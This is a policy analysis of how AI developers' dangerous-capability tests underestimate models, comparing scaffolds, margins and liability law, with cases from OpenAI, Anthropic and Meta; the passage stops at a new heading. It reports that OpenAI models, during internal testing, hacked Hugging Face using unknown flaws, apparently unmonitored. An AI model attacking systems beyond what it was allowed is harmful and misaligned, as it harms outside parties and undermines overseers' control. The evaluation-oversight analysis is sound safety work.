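A developer can improve its forecasts by checking them. Under METR's template, a developer gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date when its models will reach the next level of risk. If it published such ranges for elicitation gains, outsiders could compare them with later results. About one result in ten should exceed the 90th percentile. If half of them do, the developer's margins are too small, and after a few rounds bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

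### Claude Mythos Preview and hindsight

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Other teams then got older or smaller models to find the same software flaws that Mythos had found. If those models could already have found the flaws, their developers may have underestimated them, and Mythos may have been less of an advance than it seemed. Both conclusions depend largely on whether the teams told the models where to look.

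A team can give a model the whole program and ask it to look for flaws. The team can also name the file that contains the flaw, or paste in the faulty function and ask what is wrong with it. The last prompt is simple enough that anyone could have written it years ago, but before the flaw was public nobody would have known which function to paste. The judge therefore has to check when the information in the prompt became available, as well as when the technique did. Even the choice of program is a hint if the team chose it because Mythos had found a flaw in it.

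Suppose one of a program's 5,000 functions is faulty. A small model recognises the fault 90% of the time, but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct functions. It will probably succeed if a team shows it only the faulty function, but searching the whole program would also produce about 500 false alarms, which would take an expert about 500 hours to check at an hour each. A better model with the same 90% success rate but a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about five. Both models would score the same on a test containing only the faulty function, so a fair replication should also include correct code, such as the same function after the repair.

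A small model can still be dangerous if software checks its output. A scaffold could feed the model every function in turn and run each suspected attack to see whether it works. Such a scaffold doesn't give the model the answer, and it replaces most of the experts' hours with computing time. If outsiders found the flaws this way, in a program they had chosen without knowing it had them, the result would be good evidence that the older model was able to find them. Whether its developer should have noticed would then depend on when such scaffolds became available.

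The result of a replication also depends on which flaws are chosen. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, describes tests by the security company XBOW on open-source applications frozen at a version with a known vulnerability. In XBOW's agents, GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Someone who picked the right examples could truthfully report that GPT-5 had found the same flaws as a much newer model, while leaving out the ones it missed. A useful replication gives the success rate on every flaw in a list drawn up beforehand.

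Ziegler also reports that GPT-5.5 did better without an application's source code than GPT-5 did with it, so it isn't fair to compare an old model that has the code with a new one that doesn't. The percentages are not a test of Mythos's own discoveries, and the exact figures deserve some caution because XBOW sells automated security testing and newer models' training data may describe some of the vulnerabilities.

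Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The replications mainly concern finding flaws. Spotting a faulty line of code doesn't show that a small model can turn the fault into a working attack, so even a perfect replication wouldn't weaken Anthropic's stronger evidence, which is about exploitation.

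The seven months also show how wrong a trend can be. In the margin example, seven months of progress is worth 28 points, more than the 24 the developer set aside for six months of expected gains. Mythos was a new model, not an old one with better elicitation, but a developer that sets its margin from a trend should still expect an occasional error of this size.

### Would large margins make every model count as dangerous?

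With a six-month wait, the developer in the example needs a margin of about 41 points, so only a model that scores around 20% or less would pass. If last year's models score 25%, every new model will fail. The developer would then have to add safeguards to all of them, which costs money and blocks some legitimate work, and it couldn't use the test to identify which models need the most care.

The objection is strongest where reaching a threshold has severe consequences for the developer. At the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A company that stopped work every time it could not rule out a surprise would never build anything, so no company would keep such a rule for long. A smaller margin that companies respect is better.

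But much of the margin is needed to cover the time between tests. If the developer tests every two months instead of every six, the margin falls from 41 points to 17, and a model that scores 40% passes. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month schedule is a good reason not to repeat a full set of tests that often. A developer can instead rerun a small set of tasks with the latest scaffolds and run the full assessment only if the score rises faster than forecast.

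The developer can also scale its response to how uncertain it is. Inside the margin it might prepare safeguards, limit access or monitor use more closely, and require full protection only at the alarm. OpenAI already plans to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Companies have gone further when they couldn't rule out a danger, which shows that they can cope with treating a model as dangerous for a while. Anthropic expected in 2025 that it might spend a long period choosing the stronger safeguards even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold, and OpenAI tightened security for Astra before it had concluded that the model was Critical.

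The margin a developer needs also depends on what it can still do after release. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can add safeguards later, so the margin only has to last until the developer has run its next test and responded to the results. A developer that publishes the weights can't take them back. If people use the model for two years and elicitation adds 4 points a month, the expected gain is 96 points, and no useful model could leave that much room below the alarm. The developer would have to show either that gains will level off well below the alarm, perhaps with a worst-case fine-tuning test, or that the release adds little to what people can already do with other open models.

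## What product liability and negligence law say about reasonable effort

For almost a century, courts have had to decide what a company should have known about the dangers of its equipment or products. Like anyone judging a dispute over elicitation, they look back from a problem that is now obvious and work out what the company could have discovered at the time. The result depends heavily on what the court compares the company with. A company that did as much as its competitors may still have done less than a well-read expert would have, and even the expert may have missed something that a researcher elsewhere had already published.

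Few of these rules apply directly to a developer that underestimated its model, because nobody can sue under them until someone has suffered harm. But a judge can use them to give precise meanings to vague promises, such as OpenAI's promise to use the "best presently-available scaffolds".

### When a whole industry is behind

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds the evening before, in time for the tugs to take shelter. Neither tug received it, because the owner had supplied no radios and the masters' own sets didn't work. Only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with radios.

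In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for not having working radios. He accepted that ordinary practice usually amounts to reasonable care, but wrote that a trade can't set its own standard, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A radio cost little, worked fairly reliably if maintained, and could warn a tug's crew of dangers they couldn't learn about any other way. The lack of a radio had also made a difference, because the master of one tug, the *Montrose*, admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had received such a warning.

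The same reasoning would apply to a developer that allowed its model only one attempt at each task because its rivals did the same. The judge would ask what ten attempts would have cost, how reliably they raise scores on such tasks, and whether anyone already tested that way. Much like the radio, a larger token budget is easy to obtain, unlike a hacking platform that took specialists years to build.

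Hand's decision leaves open how far ahead of common practice a company has to be. German law has a scale for this, which the Federal Constitutional Court explained in 1978 in a case about the nuclear reactor at Kalkar:

- The accepted rules of technology are the methods that most practitioners already accept. They are easy to establish but tend to be out of date.
- The state of technology is the front of technical development, including methods that work but that most practitioners haven't taken up.
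- The state of science and technology, the standard for nuclear reactors, requires whatever precautions the latest research shows to be necessary. If nobody can yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence.

A developer follows the accepted rules if it tests as most competent teams do, for example with ordinary tools and a model that doesn't refuse. To match the state of technology, it must use the best method that someone has shown to work. The European Code sets at least this standard, because its "state of the art" goes beyond accepted best practice. Under the nuclear standard, a developer that couldn't measure a danger identified by research would have to act as though the danger were real. Anthropic's policy worked similarly until February 2026.

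### The most advanced knowledge within reach

Under a European directive of 1985, a producer is liable for harm caused by its defective products even if it took every care. Article 7(e) makes an exception, known as the development-risk defence, if the producer proves that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

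When the United Kingdom wrote this defence into its own law, it referred to what a producer of similar products might be expected to discover. The European Commission took the country to court, arguing that this wording would excuse any producer that followed its industry's usual precautions. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission couldn't point to any British court that had read the law that way. But the court also said that the defence doesn't depend on industry practice or on what the particular producer knew. The producer has to prove that the defect could not have been discovered even with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time.

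The court left national judges to decide what "accessible" means. Its adviser on the case, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had argued that an American study in an international journal has a good chance of reaching a European manufacturer, but that it would be unreasonable to hold the manufacturer to a study published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal that never leaves the region. A later English judgment, as reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, quotes this example. Tesauro was much stricter about knowledge that does circulate, and thought a single scientist's warning makes a risk foreseeable even if no other scientist shares it.

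Mr Justice Burton, who wrote the English judgment, suggested that a better example of inaccessible knowledge was unpublished research kept inside a company's laboratory. The equivalent in elicitation would be a rival's private scaffold. A scaffold that anyone can download is accessible, even if few people have noticed it. If a security company publishes the results it gets from a model but keeps its method secret, developers would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable, because they know that someone has got more out of the model, even if they don't know how. A developer's own unpublished methods should also count against it, since it could have used them.

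### A known risk that no test could find

*A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), which Mr Justice Burton decided in the Queen's Bench Division, concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions since March 1988. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for much of the period the blood authorities couldn't tell which bags were, so they argued that the defect could not have been discovered.

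Burton rejected this argument because the defence covers only unknown risks. A producer that knows some of its products are dangerous supplies all of them at its own risk, even if it can't tell which ones will cause harm. This applied to the authorities even though they were obliged to supply hospitals.

In case a higher court disagreed, Burton also considered when a test could have found the infection in a particular bag, and settled on March 1, 1990. The claimants said Japan had introduced a screening test by December 1989. British services didn't start screening until September 1991, so an infection could be legally discoverable eighteen months before the industry was looking for it.

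OpenAI calls a one-time elicitation a lower bound, so it admits that its tests may miss abilities. A critic could therefore compare it with the blood authorities, who knew the general risk but couldn't detect it in a particular bag. The admission makes it harder for OpenAI to argue later that nobody could have expected the model to do more than the test showed. OpenAI made a more specific admission in August 2026, when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, so it could hardly have called such an ability a surprise.

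The comparison is limited because doctors knew much more about infected blood than developers know about undiscovered abilities. Doctors knew which disease the blood carried and how it spread, and Burton's judgment refers to roughly one bag in a hundred being infected. The statement that tests may miss something is true of every model and every ability, so by itself it doesn't tell a developer where to look.

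### What a maker has to look for

American courts have disagreed about whether a maker should pay for harm from dangers it couldn't have discovered. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, workers said asbestos had made them ill, some after exposure that began in the 1930s. The manufacturers said American doctors hadn't recognised the danger of the low levels of dust around insulation until the 1960s. The court assumed this was true for the purposes of its ruling but still refused to allow ignorance as a defence. It reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, and that a good excuse for not knowing about a danger doesn't make the product any safer.

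The court also gave two practical reasons. It said the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so making companies pay for undiscovered dangers gives them a reason to investigate. It also doubted that a jury could work out what scientists might have discovered decades earlier with the tests available then.

The argument about research applies strongly to AI developers because they control the helpful-only models and fine-tuning access that much elicitation research needs. If they neglect that research, few others can do it. The difficulty of proof matters less for AI than for asbestos, because a judge with access to an old model can run it in any scaffold that existed when the developer tested it, whereas nobody could go back to 1935 and carry out the missing asbestos studies.

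Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because she took the antibiotic Declomycin as a small child. Lederle, its maker, said it had not known about this side effect in time to warn doctors. The court held that a maker isn't responsible for dangers nobody could have known about, remarking that a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". But a maker must have an expert's knowledge of its field and keep up with new research, and it may have to run its own tests. It must also consider informal evidence, such as complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers.

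Much of the early evidence against Lederle came from related drugs. Declomycin is a tetracycline, and researchers had reported since 1956 that tetracycline accumulated in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article described dark teeth in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. Lederle's expert answered that ordinary patients took much less, and that Declomycin had only gone on sale in 1959, too recently for anyone to have seen its effect on permanent teeth. AI developers face similar evidence when a new scaffold greatly improves last year's model. Even if nobody has shown that the scaffold works on the new model, an expert would want to check.

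Lederle, not Feldman, had the burden of proof, because a maker knows its field best and often does its own testing. Lederle had to prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available. If a maker learns of a danger after the sale, it may also have to take reasonable steps to tell the people it has already supplied.

A federal court in New Jersey confirmed in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that the change did not help asbestos companies. New Jersey also has a statutory defence for products with a dangerous design. The New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4* tells juries that a manufacturer can argue that no practical and technically feasible alternative design would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's intended function. An AI developer would find that hard to argue if a cheap filter would have blocked an attack and left ordinary use almost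 unaffected.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, is close to *Feldman* on what a seller has to know. It calls for reasonable testing before sale and treats the seller as knowing whatever that testing would have revealed. Unlike *Feldman*, it requires the injured person to prove that the danger was knowable. The rule on testing is easy to apply to an AI model. Whoever is assessing the developer reruns its test with the methods a competent team would have used, and treats the developer as having known the result.

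### Knowledge that arrives after release

The 1985 defence looks only at what people could know when the producer put the product into circulation. That makes sense for a bag of blood, but a developer can change a model on its own servers at any time. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) takes this into account, and replaces the 1985 directive for products that first go on the EU market after December 8, 2026. It expressly covers software, and its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, so a claimant would first have to persuade a court that a model is a product.

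Article 11 of the new directive keeps the development-risk defence but extends the period it covers. The manufacturer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. The most natural reading is that a developer can't rely on what was known on release day if someone publishes a scaffold that reveals the defect five months later and the model is still on the developer's servers. The developer also can't argue that the defect arose after release if the cause was its failure to supply a safety update that it could have supplied.

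The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies people already have. Courts will have to decide whether this limited ability to correct the model counts as control. Anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then puts it on the market also becomes a manufacturer. A biology start-up that retrained gpt-oss and sold the result could therefore be liable for the abilities it added.

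Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with it. For an AI model, those products would include commercial coding agents. A product isn't defective merely because a better one appears later, so new safeguards on next year's model don't prove that this year's was unsafe.

Countries can opt out of the defence. Luxembourg and Finland had excluded it under the 1985 directive when Burton gave judgment in 2001. Under the new directive, a country can keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by December 9, 2026. It can also add a new one for particular categories of product if it can show that the exclusion serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. A developer might therefore have this defence in one country but not another.

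Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the new rules on evidence make this easier. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can get a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect where one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions.

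An outside demonstration could help make an injured person's claim plausible, and so give that person access to test logs that most critics never see. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, or the loss or corruption of data they never use for work. A patient injured in a cyberattack on a hospital might qualify, but a company whose servers the attackers damaged would not. The criminals' role in the attack would not reduce what a liable developer owed the patient.

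### A scaffold published four months before release

Suppose a developer releases a model on its own servers in March 2027 and reports that it solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks. A university group had published a scaffold the previous November, in English and with its code. One rival was using it by January, and adapting it takes an engineer two weeks. In April, outsiders use the scaffold with the new model and solve 60% of the tasks. The table shows how each standard would treat the developer's failure to try the scaffold if the ability it missed later caused someone harm. The 1985 directive is included for comparison, although the new one would govern a release in 2027.

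| Standard | Question about the test | Answer in this case | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted rules of technology | Did most competent testers use the scaffold? | No, so the test was good enough | Depends on the law that applies the standard |
| State of technology | Had someone shown that it worked in practice? | Yes, so the test fell short | Depends on the law |
| State of science and technology | Had research pointed to the danger? | Yes, so the developer had to guard against it | Depends on the law |
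| *The T.J. Hooper* | Was it cheap, reliable and useful, whatever rivals did? | Probably, so the developer was careless | The injured person |
| *Beshada* | Was the product unsafe without a warning? | The publication date makes no difference | Nobody has to prove what was knowable |
| *Feldman* | Would an expert who kept up with research have found it? | Probably | The developer, that it was not reasonably available |
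| 1985 directive | Was the knowledge accessible at release? | Yes, so the defence fails | The developer, that it was not |
| 2024 directive | Was it accessible at release or while the developer kept control? | Yes, so the defence fails | The developer, that it was not |

If the group had published the scaffold in May, two months after release, a court following *The T.J. Hooper* could not call the original test careless for leaving it out, and the 1985 defence might succeed. The 2024 defence would probably fail from May onwards, because the developer still controlled the model. Under *Feldman*, the developer might have to warn its customers. If instead the rival had built the scaffold and kept it secret, the knowledge would not have been accessible, and of the court decisions, only *Beshada* would still deny the developer an excuse.

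If adapting the scaffold took a whole team six months, a court judging negligence would probably excuse the developer for not doing it. The European defence would still fail, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, however much work that took.

*Feldman* is the best guide for deciding whether a developer tested hard enough. It holds the developer to an expert's knowledge, doesn't blame it for what nobody could have known, and makes it explain what information was available. In the example, the developer would need a good reason for ignoring a public scaffold that a rival had used two months before the release. *The T.J. Hooper* is more useful for judging methods that everyone knows about but few companies use.

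### Where the comparison breaks down

Under the European directives, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A capability isn't a defect, and security companies pay for models that can find software flaws. Any defect would lie in releasing that ability without adequate safeguards, so an outsider who raises a model's hacking score from 30% to 60% has not yet shown one. The closest match in product law is probably a missing warning, since a mistaken claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability leaves people unaware of the danger. But the cases on warnings mainly protect users, who can change how they use the product, and a mistaken claim of this kind may endanger people who have never used the model.

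Whether a developer kept the promises in its safety framework is a separate question from whether it was negligent. A developer might promise only "significant effort" and keep that promise, but a court could still find its testing negligent, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a company can't set its own standard of care. Another developer might promise ten attempts per task and make only eight, when eight would have satisfied any court. It would have broken its word, but that would add little to a negligence claim.

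Strict liability is a particularly poor measure of effort. In *Beshada*, the court quoted the legal scholar Page Keeton, who saw no reason to hold a company liable for a danger that only a genius could discover while excusing it for an equally serious one that nobody could. That is a reasonable view of who should bear a loss, but a critic who cites a strict liability rule as proof of careless testing has misunderstood the rule.

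Scholars also disagree about how strict the European system is. Jane Stapleton argued in 1994 that the 1985 directive rarely demanded more than negligence law does. Burton's judgment took a stricter view and excluded any inquiry into whether the blood authorities could have avoided the infections. Courts have rarely accepted the development-risk defence. It had succeeded only once when the law firm Lovells reported on the directive in the early 2000s, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Third Report on the Product Liability Directive*. It is therefore much easier to say which excuses fail than how much research would be enough.

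The rules on proof apply better to elicitation than the rules on defects do. In *Feldman*, the court put the burden of proof on the manufacturer because it had the expertise and often did the testing, which is also true of an AI developer. A judge can reasonably ask a developer to show which methods it considered and why it rejected the ones it didn't use. But a court presumes a defect from missing evidence only after someone has made a plausible claim and the company has failed to disclose evidence it was required to disclose. A critic who has only found a gap in a system card can't presume a defect.

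## Whether the gap would have changed the safety decision

A gap between the developer's result and outsiders' results is material if closing it before release would have changed the safeguards the developer had to apply. Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards only if a model solves at least 90% of a set of hacking tasks. If it reports 5% and outsiders get 50%, it may have tested carelessly, but a better test would have led to the same decision. If it reports 88% and outsiders get 91%, the gap is much smaller, but closing it would have changed the decision.

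Meta used a set of hacking tests to rule out dangerous abilities in a model. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, one score rose from 5% to 100%. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* still concludes that the model had no dangerous hacking ability, so Meta reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning.

### How small a gap can matter

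OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench tests whether models can find mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols. OpenAI treats 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as an indicative threshold. It reported 35.75% for GPT-5.4, or 38.85% if refusals and similar cases count as successes. The higher score is above the threshold, but the difference did not affect the model's safeguards because OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology.

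OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) attributes the change to three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, CVE-Bench (breaking into web applications) and Cyber Range (attacks on simulated networks). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. Its predecessor had matched it on the puzzles but lacked the required "operational consistency".

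| Model | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range scenarios solved, of 15 | Treated as High in hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 8 | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | 12 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 11 | Yes |

OpenAI links consistency to CVE-Bench, but three points there probably didn't decide the matter, because GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex and still met all of OpenAI's thresholds. Unless OpenAI moved the cut-off, the simulated networks probably made the difference. OpenAI counts a scenario as solved after one success in 16 tries, so GPT-5.2-Codex could have matched GPT-5.4 with as few as three more successful runs, each in a different scenario. An outsider who got those three runs would have had good reason to ask OpenAI why it hadn't rated the model High.

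OpenAI published these scores without the cut-offs, so outsiders have to guess how close a model came to them. Chance can also affect which side of a cut-off a close score falls on. OpenAI has said that most evaluations carry a few percentage points of noise, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Anyone judging the developer's testing should ask for the cut-off it fixed before testing and the uncertainty in its score.

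### Thresholds and safeguards

Whether a gap matters also depends on the safeguards the model already had. The table compares models that cross a threshold with better elicitation to models that stay below it.

| | Stronger safeguards already in place | Stronger safeguards missing |
|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold | Compliance: the developer kept its safeguard rule, but may have broken a testing promise or published a false rule-out claim. Risk: limited, if the safeguards can handle the ability that outsiders found. | Compliance: the model lacks safeguards that the framework requires. Risk: people have been exposed since release, or earlier if the threshold also applies during development. |
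| Below the threshold | Compliance: no breach of the safeguard rule. Risk: low, though the safeguards may block legitimate users unnecessarily. | Compliance: no breach of the safeguard rule, unless the result uses up a promised margin. Risk: about the same today, but the next improvement may cross the threshold. |

It is hard to judge a developer that tested properly but released a model over the threshold without safeguards. In its voluntary framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy models that reach High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Read literally, that promise depends on what the model can do, so OpenAI could break it without knowing. But the framework leaves the decision to company leaders, who can act only on the evidence they have. The fairer reading is that a developer that tested properly breaks the promise only if it keeps offering the model without safeguards after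 learning of the ability.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy was stricter because it required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. An outsider could therefore have made safeguards necessary by raising enough doubt about Anthropic's result, without showing that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Adding safeguards before the evidence is in

Developers can avoid much of this dispute by treating a model as dangerous before they know whether it is. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, although it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Separate classifiers screened conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could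 leave Anthropic's systems, which make it harder to steal such a large file unnoticed. Anthropic wanted to develop and refine the safeguards before it needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI took the same approach to biology two months later. According to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company treated the product as High without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI staff member said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. In August, OpenAI also rated GPT-5 High. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the model as on the cusp of the threshold and says the company chose the rating mainly to prepare for later, stronger versions.

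The High hacking ratings for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 were also precautions. OpenAI couldn't be certain that either model had the abilities that define High, but after the three tests it could no longer rule them out. The security company Irregular, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex independently, calls High "a conservative deployment posture" in its *Model Evaluation*. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at Irregular's simulated network attacks but completed none of the longer scenarios that required planning and recovery from mistakes. A month later, GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 such scenarios. If OpenAI had waited for clear proof, it might have had very little time to build the safeguards.

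Underestimating a model matters less when the High safeguards are already in place. Even if OpenAI's tests missed 20 points of GPT-5.4's hacking ability, the framework would have required the same level of protection as long as the model was still below Critical. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High before it had definitive evidence.

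A precautionary rating covers only one model in one field. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in biology but not in hacking, where outsiders later disputed its assessment. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 without the ASL-3 safeguards because it judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold. Both releases still depended on a claim that the model was below a threshold, which takes good elicitation to support.

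The safeguards also have to exist and work. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the July 2025 launch, points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it had put the security controls for High in place. It adds that outsiders could hardly have checked such a claim. A judge who finds a High rating should ask for evidence of the safeguards before deciding that an elicitation gap was harmless.

### The next threshold up

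A developer that applies the protections for one capability threshold still has to rule out the next threshold. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, for example, it also had to rule out the need for stronger protections. Since ASL-3 was already in place, the remaining risk was that weak elicitation could lead Anthropic to wrongly conclude that the model didn't need the level above.

The next level's safeguards usually burden the developer much more, and at OpenAI they start during development. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, it isolated its testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. Developers therefore have a stronger incentive to accept a low score at this level.

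OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so underestimating Astra can't keep it out of a higher level. But a better result from outsiders could still show that its safeguards are too weak. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse would matter more if outsiders found that it could do more damage than OpenAI thought, although other safeguards might still stop those requests.

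### From a score to real danger

Capability thresholds describe what people could do with a model, and benchmarks measure something narrower. OpenAI chose its three hacking tests by studying past incidents that caused severe harm. Each incident had required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. A model that lacks any of these abilities probably doesn't meet OpenAI's High threshold. But a model that passes all three tests might not meet it either, because the tests are more limited than real attacks. One uses puzzles with attack paths written in advance, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the third uses simulated networks with no defenders to notice an intruder and respond.

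An outsider's higher score on one test can therefore leave the rating unchanged. If GPT-5.2-Codex had solved more puzzles, it would still have lacked the consistency that OpenAI required. But if an outsider raised the one score that had kept the model below High, OpenAI could no longer rule out High and, by its own reasoning, would have to add the safeguards, even if the outsider hadn't proved that the model could cause severe harm.

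In biology, a model's test scores can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. GPT-5 scored 42% on a virology troubleshooting test where the median expert scored 22%. In a randomised trial that OpenAI described in March 2026, novices tried to complete virology tasks in a real laboratory. Some had only the internet, while others could also use leading AI models, including GPT-5 from partway through the study. In the main set of tasks, 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

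OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High in biology after all. The trial is much better evidence about novices than any question-and-answer test, but it leaves room for doubt. A wider analysis estimated that AI multiplied novices' success by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled their success. Some participants also didn't use all of the models' features, such as image analysis. OpenAI replied that performance under more optimised conditions isn't the relevant standard. That is reasonable for a typical novice, but someone who knows very little biology may be very good at using AI.

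### What the developer should do with a stronger result

A developer that receives a credible outside result should first try to reproduce it with the outsider's scaffold, prompts and scoring on the same version of the model. If the result holds, the developer should use the new method on its other dangerous-capability tests and on its newer models, because a scaffold that doubles one hacking score may also undermine the developer's claim that the model lacks a different dangerous capability, one the outsider never examined.

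The developer then has to correct its report. A good correction gives the date and reason, and leaves the old score visible. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card saying that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. If the developer can no longer rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, it should add the safeguards for that threshold or restrict access while it investigates. If it decides nothing needs to change, it should explain why and say what result would have changed its mind.

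Astra shows roughly how long this takes. OpenAI announced its doubts on August 7, a day after forming them, and reached a final judgement less than four weeks later. The model might have seen the answers to one benchmark in training, so OpenAI built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. A developer with similar resources would struggle to justify taking six months to reproduce a single outside result.

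Failing to respond to an outsider's result can be a clearer breach than the original weak test. A dispute about the test may depend on what "best presently-available scaffolds" meant or whether anyone could have known about a method. Once the developer has the outsider's code and transcripts, it knows about the method, and the judge can compare the date it received them with what it did next. If it keeps repeating a rule-out claim it knows is false, it will also have trouble using California's exception for statements made in good faith. But developers receive many mistaken reports, so the duty to investigate should depend on whether the outsider supplied enough detail to repeat the work. Public silence also doesn't prove the developer ignored the result.

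### How developers responded in 2025 and 2026

Developers have sometimes changed their tests at outsiders' suggestion. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI switched to the harder version of the virology test that SecureBio recommended. Google recalculated Gemini 2.5 Pro's AI research score using METR's method but kept its conclusion.

OpenAI went further in its response to the laboratory trial, publishing the main figures, discussing the study's weaknesses, and changing its view of GPT-5. It then rated GPT-5.4 mini below High in biology, based on the trial and that model's similar test scores. In this case the outside evidence led to a lower rating, so OpenAI did not have to apply the High safeguards.

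The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is evidence for the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model attacked the company during an internal OpenAI test, using at least three previously unknown security flaws. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already indicated such an ability. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the attack seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions but promised to take its review to its internal safety group.

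A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The breach fits the second test better, if Hugging Face counts as a hardened target, because two companies' systems are not "many". But the breach doesn't establish whether GPT-5.6 Sol should be rated Critical, because the stronger model may have done the hardest parts.

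OpenAI responded to the breach by pausing some of its training for two weeks, strengthening its isolation and monitoring, and starting to rewrite its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's August 7 post restated that GPT-5.6 Sol was High and not Critical, but it didn't explain why, and it gave no rating for the unreleased model. Later that month, OpenAI also treated an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

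The missing rating matters because OpenAI was running the unreleased model with fewer refusals than usual and, according to its chief scientist, without monitoring. If the model was Critical, OpenAI had left it without safeguards that the company's own framework required.

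## Three cases judged step by step

Critics have called the developer's testing too weak in three well-documented cases: Meta's hacking tests of April 2024, Anthropic's AI research tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-5. Each case below ends with one of three grades. A breach is "supported" if the public documents make it more likely than not that the developer did less than it had promised. It is "open" if they raise a real doubt that test records or a rerun could settle. It is "not supported" if the developer had made no relevant promise or the evidence mostly suggests that it kept its promise.

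### Meta's CyberSecEval 2 and Google's Project Naptime

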